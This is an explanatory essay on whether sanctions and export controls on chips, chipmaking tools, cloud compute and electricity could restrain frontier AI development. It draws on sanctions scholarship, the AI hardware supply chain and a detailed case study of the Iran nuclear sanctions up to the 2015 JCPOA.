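# Economic sanctions on computing power, energy and chips as a means of restraining frontier AI

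## How sanctions work and what frontier AI has to buy

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or technology that governments impose for political ends. Governments have used them against apartheid in South Africa, against Iraq after it invaded Kuwait, and against the nuclear programmes of Libya, North Korea and Iran. From the late 2010s the United States applied them to advanced computing, first against Chinese telecommunications companies such as Huawei and then against China's chip and AI industries generally.

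Frontier AI looks like a natural target for sanctions. The term covers the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. That work requires hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the machines that make them, buildings to house them and electricity to run them. A state that controls one of these inputs can refuse to supply it. How much the refusal achieves depends on the state's aim, and a good deal of confusion about chip policy comes from not stating that aim.

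### The tools

"Sanction" has a broad and a narrow sense. *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (Kilcrease, 2026), a study of American economic pressure for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses the word broadly, for any economic measure that puts political pressure on a country, company or person. This includes financial bans, trade embargoes and export controls. The American embargo on Cuba, in force since the early 1960s, and a refusal to sell China a chip are both sanctions in this sense.

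An export control requires a government licence to sell or transfer listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or users. For example, under rules the United States introduced in October 2022, a company needs a US licence to ship advanced AI chips to China.

Secondary sanctions penalize firms or banks in third countries for dealing with the sanctioned target. The Iran and Libya Sanctions Act of 1996 threatened European companies that invested in Iranian oil and gas fields, but Washington waived the penalties.

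The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or tools. In 2020 the United States used it to bar chipmakers anywhere in the world from selling chips made with American machines or software to Huawei without a licence. Kilcrease explains that Washington turned to this unusual measure because an earlier restriction had left a gap. A year before, the Commerce Department had put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without permission, but the firms soon realised that they could legally keep supplying Huawei from their factories overseas. The new rule closed that gap, and it was powerful in the chip industry because almost every modern production line uses some American tools or software.

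The last two instruments both reach companies outside American territory. Secondary sanctions rely on a foreign firm's need for the dollar or the American market, while the foreign direct product rule relies on the firm's use of machines built with American technology.

### Coercion and denial

A government can impose the same export ban for two different purposes, coercion and denial. Coercion means imposing economic pain so that the target chooses to change its policy. Denial means withholding inputs so that, whatever the target chooses, it cannot do something, or can do it only later and at higher cost. An oil embargo meant to make a government negotiate is coercion. A ban on selling that government centrifuge parts is denial, and it can succeed even if the government never intends to negotiate.

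In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape uses "economic sanctions" only for coercion and measures their intensity by the national income the target loses over time. He calls attempts to weaken an adversary's military capacity "economic warfare", which he says should be judged by the change in military production. One form of economic warfare is the "strategic embargo", in which a state withholds specific critical goods to prevent or delay an improvement in an adversary's forces. Chip controls fit that description closely, so Pape's pessimism about sanctions, described below, is not directed at them.

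The distinction changes how a government should design the measure. Coercion needs a believable offer of relief, because a target that expects the restrictions to stay whatever it does has no reason to give way. When the aim is denial, lifting the restrictions gives the target what they were meant to withhold. Kilcrease found that American technology controls have mostly followed the logic of denial, since officials did not expect the target to stop seeking military advantage and until recently described the controls as non-negotiable.

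In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, written for the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, Goswami argues that denial works best when the states imposing it control the supply chain tightly and cooperate with one another. He classes nuclear technology as meeting both conditions, and supercomputers as combining tight control with weak cooperation, which left room for the target to buy through countries outside the arrangement. Encryption software in the 1990s met neither condition, and restrictions on it achieved little. Goswami adds that the objective may be anything from permanent refusal to a short delay that brings a country to the bargaining table, and that a regime should be judged against the objective of the states imposing it.

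Kilcrease considers it practically impossible to deny a technology completely and treats added cost and lost time as the realistic goal. This makes success hard to measure. Analysts can observe whether a government conceded to coercion, but to say how long restrictions delayed a government, they have to estimate where it would have been without them, and such estimates leave plenty of room for disagreement.

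### Holding back a rival, or stopping everyone

Under the Biden administration, American controls on AI chips were meant to keep the United States as far ahead of China as possible in the technologies officials considered critical. The administration's last large measure, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, proposed caps on the number of advanced chips that other countries, including allies, could receive. One of its explicit purposes was to keep a significant share of the world's computing power in the United States.

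Other work starts from the worry that advanced AI could be dangerous whoever builds it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes ways governments could use control over chips to enforce bans on reckless or malicious development. Not every author endorses all of these possibilities, which include physical limits on how many chips a user can link together, a requirement that several parties consent before a risky training run starts, and measures to change the overall pace of AI progress.

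The two aims can share tools, such as a register of who owns which chips, but a measure can serve one without serving the other. If an export control diverts a shipment of chips from a laboratory in Shenzhen to one in Texas, it helps America lead, but frontier AI may advance just as fast as before, or faster. The diversion makes a dangerous system less likely only if the Texan laboratory is more careful, or if the Chinese one would otherwise have built such a system first.

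Sanctions also have a legal limit. A state imposes them on foreigners but needs domestic law to restrain companies on its own territory, and most frontier AI companies are American. Evidence that export controls have set China back therefore bears mainly on the first aim. It also matters for the second, because it shows that governments can withhold chips from somebody, but it doesn't show who would withhold them from the leader.

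### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known count of outcomes comes from a project that Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott began in 1982 at what is now the Peterson Institute for International Economics, with Kimberly Elliott as co-author. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 174 cases from the First World War to 2000. Some cases had several targets, goals or phases, so the database holds 204 observations. The book counts 70 of these observations, or 34 per cent, as at least partial successes.

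Their success rate depends heavily on how they defined success. They gave each observation one mark from 1 to 4 for how far the sender (the state imposing the sanctions) got what it wanted, and another from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two and counted a product of 9 or more as success, so a case needs at least a 3 on both scales. A campaign that achieved everything, with sanctions playing only a minor part, scores 4 × 2 = 8 and counts as a failure. If they had looked at the policy result alone, their success rate would have been 54 per cent.

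Success rates varied with the size of the demand. Sanctions with modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner, succeeded 51 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for regime change, 31 per cent for impairing an adversary's military potential, 30 per cent for other major policy changes and 21 per cent for disrupting minor military adventures. Sanctions succeeded in 46 per cent of cases where the two countries had been on cordial terms and in 19 per cent where they had been antagonists. Seven of the nine successes against antagonists involved military force or the threat of it. Sanctions succeeded in 47 per cent of cases against democracies and 28 per cent of cases against autocracies.

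Because these features overlap, Hufbauer and colleagues also fitted a logit model, a standard method for estimating the probability of success from many features at once. Few features remained linked to success, but a modest goal, a more democratic target and a higher cost to the target all raised the chances. In the basic version of the model, each additional percentage point of national income lost multiplied the odds of success by about 1.2. The model left most of the variation between successes and failures unexplained, and they warn that personalities and luck may decide a given case.

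Pape reviewed the second edition of the same database, which listed 40 of its 115 cases as successes, and accepted only five of the 40, a little over 4 per cent of all cases. He argued that direct or indirect use of force had settled the dispute in 18 of the 40. In eight he found no evidence that the target had made the demanded concession. Six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were indeterminate. He thought sanctions rarely succeed because nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than submit to foreigners, capable administrations find substitutes for what they have lost, and unpopular rulers can push the burden onto groups outside their circle of supporters.

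Elliott replied in 1998 that Pape had misunderstood the question she and her colleagues were asking, which was whether and how sanctions contributed to the outcomes governments wanted. She said they had never claimed that sanctions alone caused those outcomes. Pape stood by his findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998).

The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as whether a particular government conceded anything. But most of the gap comes from the 18 cases that involved force, and both sides can be right about those. The higher figure is more relevant to a minister who already has warships on station and wants to know whether an embargo will help, and the lower one to someone who hopes to restrain a nuclear-armed state by economic means alone. Later scholarship is closer to the optimists' view. CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019) reports an academic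 consensus that sanctions produce some meaningful change of behaviour in about 40 per cent of cases.

These percentages don't transfer easily to chip controls because they mostly measure coercion rather than denial. The "military potential" category comes closest to denial, but it includes the two world wars, and Hufbauer and colleagues still concluded that sanctions are "seldom effective in impairing the military potential of an important power". The targets were also typically small. The median sender's economy was about 105 times the size of its target's, and no country has that advantage over China or the United States.

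### Twenty American cases

Kilcrease covers fewer cases but includes technology denial. She selected 20 cases in which the United States put pressure on other states through old-style embargoes, modern financial sanctions, technology denial or coercive tariffs. She judged each by whether the United States achieved its stated goal, and rated five as successes, six as mixed and nine as failures. The successes include the AI and chip controls on China. She separately rated every case on a three-step scale against 11 criteria commonly associated with effective pressure.

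| Criterion | What earns the best rating |
|---|---|
| Clear and realistic goals | The policy goal is clear and achievable, and so is the part that economic pressure will play |
| Military backing | The United States openly used force against the target |
| Effective chokepoint | The United States controls a critical point of supply, alone or in full coordination with others |
| Reversibility | Negotiators explicitly exchange relief for a change in behaviour |
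| Effect on political incentives | Pressure makes the target's leaders more willing to accommodate American demands |
| Allied alignment | Allies coordinate fully |
| Participation by non-allies | Other countries have reasons to join in |
| Implementation | The government funds and enforces the measures adequately |
| International legitimacy | The United Nations or a broad group of states supports the pressure |
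| Sustainability for the US economy | The measures carry no meaningful cost at home |
| Systemic effects | No long-term damage to American leverage is in prospect |

Kilcrease says that no numerical relation connects the criteria to the verdicts, and that in some cases a single criterion outweighs all the rest. For technology denial, that criterion is the chokepoint, a stage of supply controlled by so few firms or states that they can cut others off. Military backing, reversibility and political incentives matter much less, because a denial campaign does not depend on the target changing its mind.

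The study is more useful as a list of things to check than as a tally. The verdicts are one expert's judgement, which she checked with other specialists, and she picked the cases for variety, so five out of 20 is not an estimate of how often pressure works. Her overall rating also records whether Washington got its way by any means. Venezuela moved from "failure" to "mixed" because American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro, which is the kind of credit Pape had objected to.

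### The inputs, from design to electricity

Applying the chokepoint criterion to AI requires looking at its supply chain. AI developers combine data, algorithms and compute (the computing power used to train or run a model). Data, code and trained models are easy to copy and can be shared without giving them up, but chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues point out that sellers can withhold chips, officials can count them, large installations can be detected by their size and power consumption, and a handful of firms dominate several of the steps in making chips.

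The supply chain starts with chip design. Nvidia, a Californian company that outsources manufacturing, designs the chips that provide most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware. Google, Amazon and AMD, also American, design most of the rest, and Huawei is the leading Chinese alternative. A rich enough customer can design its own chips instead of relying on Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025 because of its own TPU chips. American firms also dominate the market for the specialised software that engineers use to design chips, so Washington has leverage over this stage through both the chip designers and the software.

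The essential suppliers of chipmaking machines are American, Dutch and Japanese. Supply is most concentrated in lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that produces them commercially. A competitor would also have to replicate ASML's supply chain, since many of the machine's components each come from a single Western source. The three countries therefore have nearly total control over this stage, but the Dutch and Japanese governments hold much of that control, and the United States has to persuade or pressure them.

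Fabrication, the manufacture of the chips themselves, is just as concentrated. Kilcrease describes Taiwan's TSMC as the only company that can produce cutting-edge AI chips. Export controls on finished chips work only if TSMC complies. But punishing TSMC for a violation would be risky, because American chip designers also depend on it and Washington has been trying to persuade it to build factories in the United States.

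An AI processor is of little use without fast memory, so manufacturers mount stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside it to keep it supplied with data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. Production is less concentrated than in lithography, but two friendly governments could still cut off the supply if they agreed to.

Finished chips go into data centres, whose owners are mostly American. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. The share is approximate because the data do not capture every owner. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop some of the best-known models, mostly rent capacity from cloud companies. Renting matters for sanctions because a developer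 can use a chip in another country without importing it. A control that covers only shipments misses this use, but a rule for cloud companies could reach many developers through a few providers.

Electricity is the exception, because no company or group of states controls the supply. Any large country can generate its own power, and an outsider can interfere only with the fuel or equipment that the country imports. In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the consumption of New York City, according to Epoch AI figures in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Local shortages may delay a data centre by years, but they are not chokepoints, because nobody abroad can choose to create or end them.

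Cutting off electricity stops computation at once, while an embargo on chips stops only growth, because the target keeps the chips it has already bought and can use them for years. Losing that growth is still serious in an industry expanding this fast. Epoch AI raised its total from 15 million H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip, with the same combined peak speed) in January to about 20 million by May, and put the industry's capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

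### How much computing a training run takes

Training is the process in which a model learns from data. Its size in operations, usually abbreviated FLOP, is a product of four terms:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the developer achieves in practice. It is well below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for memory and for each other.

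Take Nvidia's B300, which by January 2026 brought in the majority of the company's AI revenue. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, its peak is about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 of them at 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. Then:

100,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

At up to 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips would draw as much as 140 megawatts, before any allowance for cooling or other equipment.

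Because the formula is a product, a developer can make up for a shortfall in one term with more of another. With a quarter of the chips, the same run takes 400 days. With 100,000 H100s, which perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, it takes 250 days, or the developer can finish on time by finding 250,000 of them. Export controls thus add time, expense and power use, which a target with older chips and plenty of electricity can choose to accept. Substitution is imperfect, since larger numbers of weaker chips spend more time communicating, which lowers utilisation. Better algorithms help the target by reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability.

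The formula also describes a single training run, but a developer needs chips for experiments and for serving customers too. A company under embargo could keep its largest run going by diverting chips from its customers, and a government could commandeer capacity from other firms. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute is not used by the top frontier laboratories, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand their compute faster than the world total has grown. Until the leading developers have taken up the remaining compute, a cut in chip production would not necessarily slow their largest training runs.

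## Iran to 2015: the sanctions that led to a nuclear agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The agreement, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), is the best-known case of a government accepting limits on a strategic technology after economic pressure. Kilcrease rates the American sanctions campaign up to 2015 as a success, although the United States left the agreement in 2018 and later went to war with Iran.

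Iran faced two sanctions campaigns. From 2006 the United Nations Security Council tried to keep nuclear equipment and materials out of the country, which was mainly a policy of denial. From 2010 the United States and the European Union also used coercion, cutting Iran's income, above all from oil, so that its leaders would negotiate. Iran's nuclear programme kept growing under both campaigns until late 2013.

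### Denying nuclear goods

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Iran raises that share, or enriches the uranium, in gas centrifuges, whose tall rotors spin fast enough to separate slightly lighter molecules from heavier ones. Each centrifuge enriches the uranium only slightly, so engineers connect up to about 170 of them in a "cascade". The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel, at a few per cent uranium-235, or weapons material, at about 90 per cent, which is why other governments objected to a programme that Iran described as peaceful.

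In resolution 1737 of December 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and barred other states from supplying goods for enrichment or for ballistic missiles. Three more sanctions resolutions followed, ending with resolution 1929 of June 2010. By then the Council had imposed an arms embargo, travel bans and asset freezes, and had called on states to seize prohibited cargo. It also created a Panel of Experts, with eight members appointed by the UN secretary-general, to monitor compliance. The panel's *Final Report* (2011) concluded that the bans were slowing the nuclear and missile programmes, but that Iran was still enriching uranium and was evading the sanctions in every area.

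Iranian buyers used front companies, middlemen and false paperwork. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2013) describes an order for 1,767 valves for a heavy-water reactor at Arak, a type that can produce plutonium for bombs. The buyers first planned to buy them all in Germany. When German officials began to look closely at such exports, the Iranian agent had some made in another country. Reportedly, 1,163 valves reached the company building the reactor. In Sweden, an agent with no training in engineering equipment tried to export 18 valves by putting an Iranian address on the shipping document after customs had received the details. Two Swedish banks had reported the agent's company for suspicious transactions.

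Many of these goods fell below the technical thresholds for export controls. Valves, process controllers and steel bellows have ordinary industrial uses, and in several cases the panel could not establish whether a shipment was for nuclear work. Enforcement was also patchy. Three years after resolution 1929, more than half of the UN's member states had not reported on how they were carrying it out.

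The bans did more damage where Iran needed a material that few countries could make. Its standard centrifuge, the IR-1, was a copy of an unreliable Pakistani design. Iran planned to replace it with the IR-2m, which has two carbon-fibre rotor tubes joined by a bellows, a flexible section made of a very strong alloy called maraging steel. In *Iran's Advanced Centrifuges*, Albright and Walrond (2011) argued that Iran was short of both materials. A sister model, the IR-4, used carbon fibre for the bellows too, although a reliable carbon-fibre bellows is harder to make. Iranian engineers were also trying to replace steel end caps with weaker aluminium ones, and Albright and Walrond saw no technical reason for this unless steel was scarce. Iran announced in August 2011 that it was making its own carbon fibre, but Albright and Walrond judged the quality too poor for rotors.

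The shortage mattered because the new machines were much more productive. In 2011 an IR-1 at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, delivered about 0.75 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment work, a year. Albright and Walrond expected 3 to 4 from an advanced machine in regular production. A thousand of these could have roughly matched the output of the whole existing plant. Iran began testing this generation in early 2008 but did not start installing the IR-2m in the main plant until early 2013. By the end of that year it had installed about 1,000 but had not begun enriching with them.

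This is good evidence of delay, but it is indirect. Albright and Walrond inferred the shortages from design choices, and Iran might have been late anyway because it was still learning to build a difficult machine. They also expected sanctions only to slow the programme, and Iran did eventually deploy advanced centrifuges in large numbers. The Institute for Science and International Security, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges*, attributes a three-year lull in their deployment to the limits in the JCPOA, after which Iran sped up. Caves and Lincy (2025), in *Maximum Pressure on Iranian Arms Production*, thought it was too late for any export restriction to keep Iran from making enough material for a small arsenal. The delay from the procurement bans was useful only if other policies took advantage of it.

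### Cutting Iran's income

Oil and gas brought in 70 to 80 per cent of Iran's export earnings and at least half of government revenue, according to Kilcrease. The United States had bought almost nothing from Iran for decades, so it could reduce that income only by changing what foreigners did, and it relied on secondary sanctions to do that.

The Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act of 2010 (CISADA) threatened foreign companies that invested in Iranian oil and gas, and most large Western energy companies soon left. It also threatened foreign banks. A foreign bank usually needs a correspondent account at an American bank to make payments in dollars, and CISADA let the Treasury close that account if the foreign bank did significant business with Iranian banks on an American blacklist. David Cohen, the Treasury official in charge of sanctions, told the Senate that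 the threat alone had driven the overwhelming majority of banks away from those Iranian banks. *Iran Sanctions* (Cohen, 2013) reported that the Treasury had used the power against only two banks, one Chinese and one Iraqi.

On 31 December 2011 President Obama signed a defence law whose section 1245 extended the threat to anyone dealing with Iran's central bank, which received most of the country's oil payments. European governments added three measures in 2012:

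- **An oil embargo.** The EU stopped importing Iranian crude from July. Its members had bought nearly 600,000 barrels a day in 2011.
- **An insurance ban.** European firms could no longer insure or reinsure tankers carrying Iranian oil, wherever the oil was going. Those firms dominated the market, so the ban also hit buyers in Asia.
- **Removal from SWIFT.** SWIFT is the Belgian network that carries most international payment instructions between banks. In March it disconnected blacklisted Iranian banks to comply with EU law.

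The insurance ban had a sharp but short effect. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) reported in *The Availability and Price of Petroleum and Petroleum Products* (2012) that Iranian exports had fallen steeply in July, when Japan and South Korea had trouble insuring cargoes. By October most of Iran's customers had found other insurance.

Large fines made the American threats credible. The United States had been fining banks since 2009, and the largest fine came in 2014, when the French bank BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion for breaking American sanctions, including those on Iran. That fine helps explain why banks stayed away from Iran even after the JCPOA. It can't explain why Iran began to make concessions, because Iran had already accepted an interim agreement in November 2013.

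### How the oil exception worked

A flat ban on buying Iranian oil could have gone wrong in two ways. China or India might have ignored it, and Washington would then have had to punish some of the world's largest banks or back down. A sudden loss of Iranian oil might also have pushed the world price so high that Iran lost little money. Cohen explained that Congress wanted buyers to cut their purchases gradually for this second reason. The law worked as follows:

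1. The president decided, using regular EIA reports, whether other producers could supply enough oil for buyers to reduce their purchases from Iran. If they could not, the oil sanctions would not apply.
2. If they could, any foreign bank that handled significant oil payments with Iran's central bank risked losing its access to the American financial system.
3. The secretary of state could exempt a country's banks for 180 days if that country had "significantly reduced" its purchases of Iranian crude.
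4. To renew the exemption, the country had to reduce its purchases again.
5. From February 2013, exempt countries also had to keep Iran's oil money in local accounts. Iran could spend it only on trade with that country or on humanitarian goods.

In March 2012 Obama made the finding in step 1. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on the Presidential Determination* (2012) acknowledged that the oil market was tight but found that there was enough non-Iranian oil for large cuts. When journalists asked how large a cut had to be, officials on the White House's *Background Conference Call on Presidential Determination* refused to name a percentage and said that they judged each country separately. The official guidance in Iran Watch's *FAQs regarding Section 1245 of the National Defense Authorization Act* (2012) lists what they considered, including the size of the reduction and the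 cancellation of future contracts. This vagueness let Washington accept whatever cut each buyer could manage and then ask for more.

The five main buyers outside Europe risked losing either Iranian oil or their banks' access to dollars. EIA's *Under sanctions, Iran's crude oil exports have nearly halved in three years* (2015) gives their purchases in 2011 as 550,000 barrels a day for China, 320,000 for India, 315,000 for Japan, 250,000 for South Korea and 185,000 for Turkey. An immediate halt would have forced them to replace 1.6 million barrels a day. The exception let them keep part of the trade and their banks' access to dollars, provided they kept reducing their purchases.

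Japan and ten EU countries qualified in March 2012, and India, South Korea and Turkey followed in June. China qualified on 28 June, the day the oil sanctions took effect, bringing the total to 20 economies (Clinton, 2012, *Statement by Secretary Clinton Regarding Significant Reduction of Iranian Crude Oil Purchases*). In November 2013 China, India, South Korea and Turkey qualified again because of "additional significant reductions" over the previous six months, according to a State Department announcement (American Presidency Project, 2013).

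China's decision not to buy the oil that others had given up mattered as much as its own reductions. American officials said in March 2012 that they had seen no such "backfilling". Washington may have received more credit for this than it deserved, since Chinese buyers were also arguing with Iran about contract terms that winter. Still, Iran's total exports fell from 2.5 million barrels a day before the exceptions to 1.1 million at the end of 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service.

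### Where the replacement oil came from

The sanctions would not have worked if buyers could not find other oil. In March 2012 the United States was pressing Saudi Arabia to pump more, according to Reuters' *Balancing Act* (2012), which described the kingdom as the only producer with spare capacity. By autumn the EIA estimated Saudi output at about 1 million barrels a day above its average for the previous three years, which was close to the volume Iran had lost. The United States was producing 1.3 million barrels a day more than its own three-year average, and Libya and Iraq were also exporting more.

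Oil stayed expensive. The price of Brent, the international benchmark, rose above $125 a barrel in March 2012, partly because traders feared that Iran would disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. It fell to about $91 by the end of June. EIA's *Crude oil prices peaked early in 2012* (2012) attributes the fall partly to a slowing world economy. Brent averaged $111.67 over the whole year, compared with $111.26 in 2011, according to EIA's *2012 Brief* (2013). The extra supply therefore prevented a lasting rise, but every additional barrel the Saudis pumped left a smaller reserve for the next disruption, as MEED's *Riyadh boosts oil production to counter rising oil prices* pointed out.

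Because oil prices stayed stable, Iran bore the full cost of its lost sales. At the average 2012 price, selling 1.25 million fewer barrels a day cost it about $4.2 billion a month, which fits Cohen's estimate of $3 billion to $5 billion. With its exports halved, Iran would have needed the price to double to keep its revenue unchanged.

### A shrinking economy and a growing programme

The Treasury estimated that Iran's economy shrank by 5 to 8 per cent in 2012, its first contraction in 20 years. Official inflation reached about 30 per cent. The Treasury had an interest in showing that its sanctions worked, and Cohen conceded that Iranian mismanagement had made matters worse.

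*Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* (Laudati and Pesaran, 2021) tries to isolate the effect of sanctions. Iran has been under some sanctions almost continuously since 1979, so it is poorly suited to the common methods of comparing a country before and after a policy, or with similar countries that did not adopt it. The paper instead uses daily coverage in six leading newspapers to build an index of how intense the sanctions were over time. It includes the index in a structural vector autoregression, a set of equations in which the exchange rate, money supply, inflation and output all depend on one another and on their own past values. Laudati and Pesaran used this model to trace the effects of tighter sanctions while controlling for oil prices, growth abroad and other global conditions.

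Laudati and Pesaran found that the rial, Iran's currency, fell first and by more than was warranted. Inflation rose and output dropped soon afterwards. They estimate that without sanctions the economy could have grown by 4 to 5 per cent a year between 1989 and 2020 instead of 3 per cent, which would have made it between a third and four-fifths larger by the end of the period. But the estimate includes the effects of the corruption and distortions that sanctions encouraged, which the method can't separate from the direct effects of sanctions. About 83 per cent of the variation in output growth remained unexplained. They also found that the economy adapted fairly quickly to each new shock.

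The nuclear programme moved in the opposite direction.

| | Before the oil sanctions | During the oil sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Oil exports, barrels a day | 2.6 million (2011) | just under 1.3 million (2013) |
| Price of one dollar on the open market | 16,000 rials (January 2012) | about 36,000 rials (April 2013) |
| Installed centrifuges | about 8,000 (late 2011) | about 19,000 (late 2013) |

The centrifuge counts come from international inspectors and overstate the growth in output, because only about half the machines were enriching uranium at the end of 2013. Even so, the economic damage did not deprive the programme of funds. Iran was still selling around $50 billion of oil a year at 2012 prices, although it could not spend all the money freely. A government can also protect a favoured project while its citizens become poorer. The idle machines may have been useful in negotiations,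 since Iran could offer to remove them without losing production.

### Civilians and cautious banks

American law exempted food, medicine and medical devices, and the United States and its partners said they did not want to hurt ordinary Iranians. Iranians still had trouble getting medicine. Kilcrease describes widespread shortages of important goods, worsening health problems and rising poverty.

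Much of the problem was how banks assessed risk. A European bank might earn a small fee for processing an Iranian hospital's payment, but if the payment turned out to involve a blacklisted company, the bank could lose its American accounts or pay an enormous fine. The rules made that danger hard to rule out. Under the official guidance, a bank acted "knowingly" if it should have known about a forbidden connection, and the Treasury would decide whether a transaction was "significant" based on all the circumstances. Payments for humanitarian goods other than food, medicine and medical devices had no automatic exemption. The safest policy was to refuse all Iranian business, legal or not, and many banks did. Laudati and Pesaran note that large drug companies avoided Iran for similar reasons.

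They also found damage more lasting than shortages. When sanctions tightened, the numbers of schools and teachers fell, the ratio of girls to boys among students dropped, and women left the labour force. They suggest the government may have cut education budgets as its oil income shrank.

Kilcrease argues that this harm created a strong constituency for negotiations, particularly in the middle class. If she is right, the sanctions worked partly through the suffering of people who did not control nuclear policy, whether or not the designers intended this.

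### What Iran accepted

The negotiators first reached an interim agreement in November 2013. Iran froze most of its nuclear programme and stopped enriching uranium above 5 per cent. The United States stopped pressing buyers of Iranian oil to cut their purchases further, which left exports at 1.0 to 1.1 million barrels a day while talks continued, according to the Senate Energy Committee. The final agreement of July 2015 went much further.

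| | Before the agreements | JCPOA limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | about 19,000 | 6,104 IR-1s, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
| Highest level of enrichment | nearly 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stockpile of low-enriched uranium | roughly 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain | enriching | no uranium enrichment | 15 years |

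Iran also disabled the core of the Arak reactor. Inspectors gained the right to monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and uranium from the mines for 25.

American officials said that these limits lengthened Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that a bomb requires 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Starting from natural uranium, that takes about 4,800 SWU. Starting from uranium at 3.67 per cent, it takes only about 1,300, because most of the work lies in the early stages. Before the agreement, Iran had plenty of low-enriched uranium and about 10,000 working centrifuges, each delivering 0.75 SWU a year:

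1,300 ÷ (10,000 × 0.75) ≈ 0.17 years, or about two months

Under the JCPOA, the permitted stockpile contained enough uranium for only about a quarter of a bomb. Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium, which raises the total to roughly 3,900 SWU:

3,900 ÷ (5,060 × 0.75) ≈ 1.03 years

The stockpile limit mattered as much as the centrifuge limit. If Iran had kept its old stockpile, the remaining 5,060 centrifuges could have produced enough uranium for a weapon in about four months. This estimate excludes the time Iran would need to rearrange its cascades and build the weapon.

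In return, the UN and EU lifted most of their nuclear sanctions in January 2016, and the United States suspended its oil and banking sanctions against foreigners. To reassure countries that feared Iran would cheat, the agreement included a "snapback" procedure. If a party complained of serious violations, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return on their own.

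Oil exports soon recovered to about 2.5 million barrels a day. Relief was less complete in banking. Governments had scared banks out of Iran with a few threats and fines but could not order them to return, and the banks still feared fines and knew that the sanctions could come back.

### Why Iran agreed

Iran's negotiators asked for sanctions relief, and Hassan Rouhani won the presidential election of June 2013 after promising to obtain it, which suggests that sanctions worked. But economic damage alone does not seem to explain the timing. In early June Cohen told the Senate that Iran's leaders had not changed their "fundamental strategic calculus" on the nuclear programme. The July edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2013), a briefing for Congress, likewise found that the economic damage had not compelled them to compromise. The December edition credited the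 same damage with bringing Iran to accept the interim agreement. Oil exports had fallen in those months from about 1.25 million to 1 million barrels a day, which hardly accounts for the reversal, and the larger change was that Rouhani had taken office.

Rouhani's election helps explain why talks moved quickly in the second half of 2013. It can't be the whole cause, because Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had the last word on nuclear policy and had allowed secret talks with American officials in Oman before Rouhani won. The election and sanctions also aren't competing explanations, since economic hardship was one of the reasons people voted for Rouhani.

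Others credit the threat of war. Kilcrease reports that American sanctions officials considered a credible threat of military strikes essential to their leverage. Iran's behaviour provides some evidence for this. In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN that Iran must not accumulate enough uranium enriched to 20 per cent for a bomb. Iran stayed below that amount by turning some of its stock into reactor fuel, which the UN panel thought might partly have been an attempt to calm foreign fears. But Iran kept adding centrifuges during this period. The threat seems to have discouraged Iran from exceeding the uranium limit without persuading it to reduce its enrichment capacity. Expecting an attack also gives a country a reason to want a bomb.

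Sabotage probably contributed least to the agreement. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed perhaps 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010, and assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. These attacks delayed Iran's programme and deprived it of expertise. But Iran replaced the destroyed machines and then more than doubled its number of centrifuges, so by 2013 it was negotiating with a larger programme than it had when Stuxnet struck.

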